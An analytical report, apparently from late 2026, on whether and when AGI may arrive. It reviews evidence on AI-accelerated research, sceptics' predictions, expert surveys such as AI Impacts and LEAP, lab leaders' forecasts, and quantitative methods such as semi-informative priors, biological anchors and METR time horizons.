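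The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford University, publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years. In the 2026 edition, the panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel also sees scaling running into limits on data and compute, which is shifting attention towards reasoning and computation at the time of answering. This describes OpenAI quite well from 2023 to 2025 but less well in 2026, when the company's pretraining improved faster than at any earlier time on record. The limits may still be real, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of data or chips for a while.

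### Can AI take over the research?

AI systems now do some of the research that produces better algorithms. If they speed up that research, they could bring forward an AGI that would have taken people alone decades to build.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models are good at choosing experiments, using eight tasks that each posed an open-ended problem in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to design the next one. This cycle could continue for up to 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. Because every model had the same coding agent, programming skill made little difference. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard.

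Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Perhaps scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher reaches the expert's score much sooner without finishing much higher.

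TasteVal gave the models their research problems, and models seem to be worse at deciding which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and another human researcher an estimated 77%. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to come up with better questions. According to Stewart, Epoch tested whether AI can automate AI research and concluded "not yet" in October.

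AI could still speed up research without running it. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The evidence for a change of pace comes largely from models that Anthropic hasn't released. On public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change.

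Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public tests may not replace the missing evidence, because the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

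By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, reported no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the company's previous trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

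Automating much of a company's coding can speed up its projects less than expected. If coding takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 73% as long as before. AI could also be helping even when progress is steady, because research may be getting harder and progress might otherwise have slowed.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, put more weight on AI's contribution in an interview that The News International published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's help in building its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report is better evidence on speed because it rests on measurements, and people's impressions of their own productivity can be badly wrong. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial it ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers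 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved much since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their effect.

Whether a speed-up would feed on itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI does the research, better algorithms increase research effort. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one even without more chips, but if it is below 1, the process fades. Companies haven't published the data needed to calculate the ratio. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their research AI performs and how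 they divide their compute, which would help with the calculation.

### What the sceptics predicted

Most AI researchers surveyed in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Critics have given several reasons, some of which can be checked against what happened in 2026.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that AI needs a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions and is learned largely from video and other sensory data. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company based on this idea. If LLMs can't learn enough about the world from text, they should remain poor at planning and physical reasoning.

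In talks in 2023, LeCun also argued that LLMs must become unreliable over long outputs because errors accumulate. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error the model couldn't recover from, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that errors can't be undone. Models now detect and correct many of their own mistakes, and they can use other programs to check their work. Claude Fable 5.2 worked for 30 hours on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a single uncorrected error would have made the proof fail. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the prediction about planning. There is less evidence on physical reasoning. Stewart reports that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly,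 but spotting a mistake is much easier than assembling the furniture. LeCun may turn out to be right about robots but not about cognitive work, which is what matters for the definition of AGI used here.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks trained on ever more data will stay unreliable, making confident errors that a sensible person wouldn't. But he was wrong about AI's recent advances in mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict them, in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

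Marcus has been closer to right about reliability. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. Its figures imply that in September, OpenAI's models could do real research tasks 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person no more than about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks gave nearly 27 hours. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since no system could succeed 80% of the time if more than a fifth of them were impossible or hopelessly vague. But Epoch's experience with its own staff's work also suggests that models do worse on ordinary jobs than on tidy tests.

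Reliability has improved, however, and the effect can be large and sudden. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on training at OpenAI, says that AI progress suddenly feels real because the tools have become reliable enough to be useful in practice. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step job without a mistake 61% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% a step increases that to 95%. Marcus's objection would rule out AGI only if these improvements stopped, and there is little sign of that so far.

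François Chollet argued against equating skill with intelligence, which implied that highly skilled systems would still fail on anything new. The results of 2026 largely contradict that prediction. The criticism that these systems learn inefficiently still stands, and it matters most in fields with little training data.

Recent results do less to address an objection from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Supporters of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human expertise. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called LLMs a dead end because they learn to imitate people and then stop learning. He expects systems that keep learning from the consequences of their actions, as animals do all their lives, to overtake LLMs.

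Patel compares today's models to a series of saxophone students. Each plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes. But notes may be enough for work that depends on explicit facts, and a model can learn a lot within one long task, as the TasteVal results show. A company can also train its next model on the previous one's experience, which is a form of learning on the job, but this takes months and requires replacing the old model.

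Sutton's objection is the one most likely to identify something that present methods can't supply just by getting bigger. AGI could still be near, since researchers might find a way to keep updating a model's weights safely, perhaps with AI's help. Unlike copies of a 2026 LLM, copies of such a system would start to diverge as soon as they went to work in different places, and a backup would preserve only what the system had learned by the time the backup was made.

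## What do surveys of experts say about whether and when?

The evidence on present methods doesn't show how long the remaining problems will take to solve, so several groups have asked people who work on AI for their estimates. Most of these surveys since 2012 have produced a median estimate between 2040 and 2061. But one standard question has produced medians after 2100, even though it describes almost the same achievement as another.

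### The surveys of 2012 to 2023

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The survey went to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied.

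Survey respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. About 4% answered "never" for the 50% chance, and 16.5% answered "never" for the 90% chance.

The sample was biased. The largest group, with 72 replies, came from the AGI conferences, which people who think AGI is a fantasy don't usually attend. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050, ten years later than the median for the whole sample, but only 29 of them replied.

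AI Impacts, a research group, began a larger series in 2016 with a survey of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round was the largest, with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, so the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds are fairly easy to compare.

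Some respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
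|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI barely moved, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. In the next survey, after fourteen months, the date for HLMI was 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL was 48 years earlier. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. A change in the sample may also have contributed, since AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* mentions that the group recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023.

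About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which would be a serious problem if people with unusual views were more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the results, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as career stage, but nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think about AGI. Even a survey that every researcher answered could be biased, because people who expect little progress in AI are less likely to become AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

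Researchers also disagree a great deal with one another. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably read much of the same research, so at least one must have relied on something other than shared technical knowledge.

### Every task or every occupation?

The 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are 69 years apart. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, FAOL ought to come first, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. The researchers gave contradictory answers as a group, though no individual did, because different people answered the two questions.

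The gap between the two is a puzzle because AI Impacts gave HLMI a far more demanding meaning than Müller and Bostrom did when they used the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words, as doing most professions about as well as a typical person. The gap would make sense if the bar were that low.

The earlier questions may explain part of the difference. Before the FAOL question, respondents answered questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. No such questions led up to the HLMI question, and "every task" might make respondents think of the short, well-defined problems that researchers use to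 test AI systems.

"Full automation of labour" also sounds like a change in society. Respondents were told to consider whether machines *could* do the work, not whether employers would use them, but some may have pictured the slower process of adoption anyway. This seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

The 2016 results show a large effect on typical respondents as well as on the combined forecast. When AI Impacts asked directly about HLMI, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. When it asked about particular occupations and then about all occupations, the median was 90 years. Among respondents asked for the probability within twenty years, the median fell from 10% with the first approach to 0.01% with the second.

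The more cautious conclusion is that most researchers had no settled forecast and made one up when asked. That is reasonable, but it means their answers can't be very precise. This is safer than treating one of the two questions as the better one, though each has something in its favor. HLMI gets most of the attention in news reports, and its date is easier to reconcile with the progress of 2026. The FAOL question arguably made people think harder, because they had to consider actual jobs.

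Both questions also set a stricter standard than AGI does. An AGI would not have to do physical work such as bricklaying, or do it more cheaply than a person, so researchers who gave 2047 for HLMI would presumably have given an earlier year for AGI. The surveys don't show how much earlier, and the framing effects are too large to support a reliable guess.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

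Half of AI Impacts' respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. If respondents had a clear timeline in mind, both questions would produce the same one.

In 2016, the median respondent to the first version gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent to the second version, which asked about fixed years, gave it a 30% chance. AI Impacts found that fixed-year questions also produced later forecasts for most of the other milestones.

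The numbers in the question may influence the answers. Respondents asked when there will be a 50% chance may assume that there will be such a year and estimate only which one. If they are asked instead how likely it is in ten years, they may start with a small number, such as 2%, and then feel that 50% for forty years is too big a jump. AI Impacts combines both versions, so its published dates are a compromise between two differing sets of answers.

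Analysts have to make choices when they combine individual forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and then merge the curves. For FAOL in particular, the choice of curve can affect the result as much as the answers do. If a respondent gave probabilities only for dates within the next few decades, their forecast for 2116 comes from extending the fitted curve.

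AI Impacts merged the curves by averaging the probabilities for each year. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, 40% and 30% chance of arriving by 2050. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast is above 50% even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by 2050. The median is 40%. The combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 therefore doesn't mean that half the researchers expected HLMI by then.

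### Researchers' doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom worked in universities, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

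In this survey, a researcher could choose "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035 from some new idea, so the result doesn't mean that the respondents thought AGI was unlikely, although people often cite it that way. The result also depends on what each respondent counted as a current approach. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and one respondent might have treated them as more scaling while another treated them as something new. The survey does show that early in 2025 most of these researchers thought something important was missing, but it came before the 2026 results that have contradicted some sceptical predictions.

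Interviews can bring out this kind of reasoning better than tick-box surveys. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that its participants broadly agreed that AI would first make programmers faster, then take over parts of a research project while people set the direction, and eventually run whole projects itself. All but two were willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, as though it would naturally follow. They differed widely on when this would happen and how fast.

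### The LEAP panel of 2026

The most recent survey with a detailed question about when AGI might arrive comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

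LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It has to do better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025 on at least 90% of the "economically useful non-physical tasks" in "every primarily non-physical occupation". It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than HLMI is, since it leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person. It is still demanding, because a system that was better than nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only average at editing novels would fail. A footnote in the same article instead describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. That would be even harder in one respect, because the system would have to beat the best person rather than someone at the 90th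 percentile.

The survey asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The survey also asked which year they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they are earlier than an unconditional median would be. Multiplying each of the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough unconditional estimate.

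| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. But on these figures, the typical expert thought AGI by 2050 slightly less likely than not, so the survey doesn't support the claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050".

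The remaining 20% is the probability that the typical panelist in each group gave to other outcomes, not the share of experts who think AGI will come after 2100 or never. Those outcomes include a later arrival, no arrival, and a world in which a qualifying system exists but most of the panel won't call it AGI. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because people who have seen the same models in 2026 already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, though LEAP's panelists at least have a written definition to apply.

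Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it would have answered "23%" while seeing no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute revised its report after the criticism. The 2026 AGI question is better in this respect because it asks for a probability.

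LEAP also checked whether people changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The change is modest given how quickly AI improved over those nine months, but there is little room to move up from 8 on a scale where 10 is the rise of humans.

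The panel finished answering in May, months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 round of LEAP, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 30%. Some panelists would probably give earlier dates for AGI now, although mathematics is only a small part of LEAP's definition.

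### What laboratory heads and researchers say

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take a year.

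The June range runs from about mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October range from late 2028 to late 2029. The latest date therefore moved more than a year and a half earlier in about four months, which the passage of time alone doesn't explain.

Hassabis's dates are early even though his definition of AGI is demanding. He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he expects it to have original ideas, which he thinks current models don't do well enough. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, mentions that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which would check whether a system that knew only the physics available before general relativity could come up with the theory. Few professionals at the 90th percentile could do that, so his AGI is in some ways harder to build than LEAP's.

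LEAP's median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and so must have given it less than that by 2029. Hassabis apparently thinks it more likely than not by then. He has seen unreleased models and research plans that most of the panel hasn't, and he spoke five months later. But he also runs one of the companies trying to build AGI, as well as Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May. Confidence about AGI helps such companies attract money and staff.

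澎湃新闻 cites Isomorphic's progress as one reason for the shorter estimate. If it was a reason, it was a weak one. The company planned to start its first human trial by the end of 2026, so nobody yet knew whether its drugs worked. A system that is very good at predicting how molecules bind to proteins also need not be good at anything else.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July, telling the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The word usually means a period in which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes the claim. OpenAI needs investors and customers to believe that its products are transformative. Altman's remark is also hard to use as a forecast, because it includes no date and no test that it could fail.

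Many employees below the top of these companies also think a major advance could be close. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the laboratories were very close to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These employees' pay depends on their companies' success, but the statement is unlikely to be advertising, because it asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. It doesn't show how common the view is, since nobody counted the employees who disagreed and didn't sign.

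Some people who don't work for an AI company also expect short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo isn't selling a model, but he is well known for predicting rapid progress, so his reputation is at stake. His milestone also covers only one occupation, and other kinds of cognitive work could take longer to automate.

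By November, some of the public claims were about superintelligence. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported experts as saying that it might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up AI research in a possible runaway loop. "As soon as" marks the early end of a range, so someone who gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and had a median of 2040 could sincerely say the same thing. The claim can't be compared directly with LEAP's 2050 because the two answer different questions.

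Sceptics have been just as blunt. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asserts that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had warned that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. Newport doesn't work for a company that would gain from the opposite conclusion, but writers who have taken a public position have their own reasons to stick to it. His claim is also about superintelligence and two companies, so he could be right even if AGI arrived soon.

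In a poll that made news the same month, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is an opinion about what people should do, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A researcher might favour a slowdown or a stop because AGI seems close, because present systems already do harm, or because even a small chance of disaster seems too large.

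Hassabis and the LEAP panel differ by about twenty years, and neither view is easy to dismiss. The company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, but Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while experts and especially superforecasters underestimated progress. Those forecasts were mostly about what AI would be able to do within a year or two. Getting them right is some reason to trust a person's view of 2028, but a much weaker reason to trust their view on whether AI will by then be better than nearly all professionals in every desk job.

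## How is a date for AGI calculated?

Few survey respondents and company leaders who give a date for AGI show how they arrived at it. Other forecasters have published their calculations, so anyone can repeat them with different inputs. The simplest calculation uses little more than the number of years people have spent trying to build AGI. More complex ones estimate how much computing power AGI would need, or extend a trend in what AI systems can do.

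### Seventy years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew how long people had been working on it but almost nothing about their progress. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Open Philanthropy's introduction to the paper, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, dates the field to 1956, when researchers held a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

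Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the method as a sequence of yearly trials, each with an unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster starts with a belief about that chance, as if they had already seen one success and *b* failures, so the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/(*b* + 1).

Each real failure adds one to the count. After *m* years without AGI, the chance of failing again next year is (*b* + *m*)/(*b* + *m* + 1), and the chance for the year after that is (*b* + *m* + 1)/(*b* + *m* + 2). If one multiplies *n* of these fractions together, the bottom of each cancels the top of the next. That leaves (*b* + *m*)/(*b* + *m* + *n*) as the chance of failing every time, and subtracting it from 1 gives the rule:

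chance of AGI within *n* more years = *n* / (*b* + *m* + *n*)

In 2026 *m* is 70. Setting *b* at 1 gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years, while setting it at 299 gives 10/379, or about 2.6%. The chance reaches one half when *n* equals *b* + *m*, which happens in 2097 if *b* is 1 and in 2395 if *b* is 299.

The number *b* is a count of imaginary failures that represents how hard the problem looked before anyone had tried it. Setting it at 1 gives the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is hard to take seriously. Setting it at 299 gives them a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. Seventy actual failures far outweigh one imaginary failure but are fairly minor next to 299, so the answer depends largely on the choice of *b*.

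The starting date can matter too. If serious work on AGI began only in 2012, when neural networks became good at recognising images, *m* is 14. The ten-year chance then rises to 40% with *b* at 1, but only to 3.1% with *b* at 299.

Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years, which raises the estimate if research is growing. If the next ten years contain as much research as the last seventy, they count as 70 average past years, so *n* is 70 instead of 10. With *b* at 299, the chance is then 70/439, or 16%.

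A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, because a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and nobody could give it a sensible probability. That goes a bit far, since the rule shows how much a long record of failure should lower a forecaster's confidence. But the rule leaves out nearly everything people know about AI. It counts the year in which AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as one more failure, just like 1975, and so slightly lowers the forecast for 2027. A forecaster would need to add that evidence separately, and it probably now matters more than the starting figure.

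### Enough computing to match a brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when developers could afford enough computing to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Longterm Wiki's *Biological Anchors* describes the draft report as one of the most cited formal attempts at an AI timeline. Its method has three steps:

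1. Use biology to estimate how many operations the training would take.
2. Project how many operations the largest training run could use each year, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more.
3. Adjust for better algorithms, which do the same job with fewer operations, and find the year in which the supply reaches the requirement.

Forecasters often combine the last two steps into "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

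Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which is roughly 10^24 operations if a brain does about 10^15 a second for thirty years. Another was all the computing nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Most of the remaining anchors fell between these figures and came from estimates of the computing needed to train a neural network comparable to a brain.

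A simplified calculation shows how the inputs affect the date. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading LLM of 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 operations. The table assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate from that level, and uses 10^30 operations as an example of a mid-range threshold.

| Operations needed | Date if effective compute triples each year | Date if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
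| 10^24 (one human lifetime) | 2021 | 2021 |
| 10^30 | 2034 | 2027 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2057 | 2038 |

Cotra gave each anchor a share of the probability rather than choosing one row. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30% on the three rows, the middle column would give a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2021, 70% by 2034 and 100% by 2057. Cotra's own median was about 2050 until a 2022 update moved it to about 2040.

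Some of the inputs now look outdated. Developers passed 10^24 operations within a few years without getting AGI, so a human lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods they had. Without that row, the example gives 50 out of the remaining 80, or about 63%, for 2034. Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two or three years, which now looks much too slow. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of AI's capabilities in recent years.

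Faster progress in algorithms brings the date forward, but it also makes compute a poorer measure of capability. If two models trained with the same number of operations can differ enormously in capability, a threshold in operations is hard to interpret. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August update from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, now calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

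The comparison with biology was always the weakest part of the calculation. Neural networks don't learn the way brains do or the way evolution did, so the amount of computation a brain does can't show how much a system that learns differently would need.

### Extending METR's time horizon

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do, which avoids guessing how many computing operations AGI would require. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human.

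METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to likely failure on the longest. The agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve shows an 80% chance of success, and its 50% horizon is longer.

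A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they can do. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

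The best 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, according to Todd. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 56 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.8 times to reach it. If it doubles every four months, that takes 23 months and the date is March 2028. If it doubles every seven months, that takes 41 months and the date is September 2029.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on how far back the trend starts. METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

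| Models included | Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | May 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | May 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | September 2027 |

The fastest rate may be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so a trend that starts with models like it includes some of this easy growth.

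Progress was still fast after that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. About four months therefore seems the best single estimate of the doubling time.

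There is reason to expect slower progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. Once it uses a large part, it can't keep growing faster than their total compute. The post predicted that this would slow the trend in 2026 or 2027. In October Todd also thought the 80% horizon was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. A model had reached 3 hours in April, so that would be only one doubling in eight months. If that model was unusually good for its time, an extrapolation that starts from it will give too early a date.

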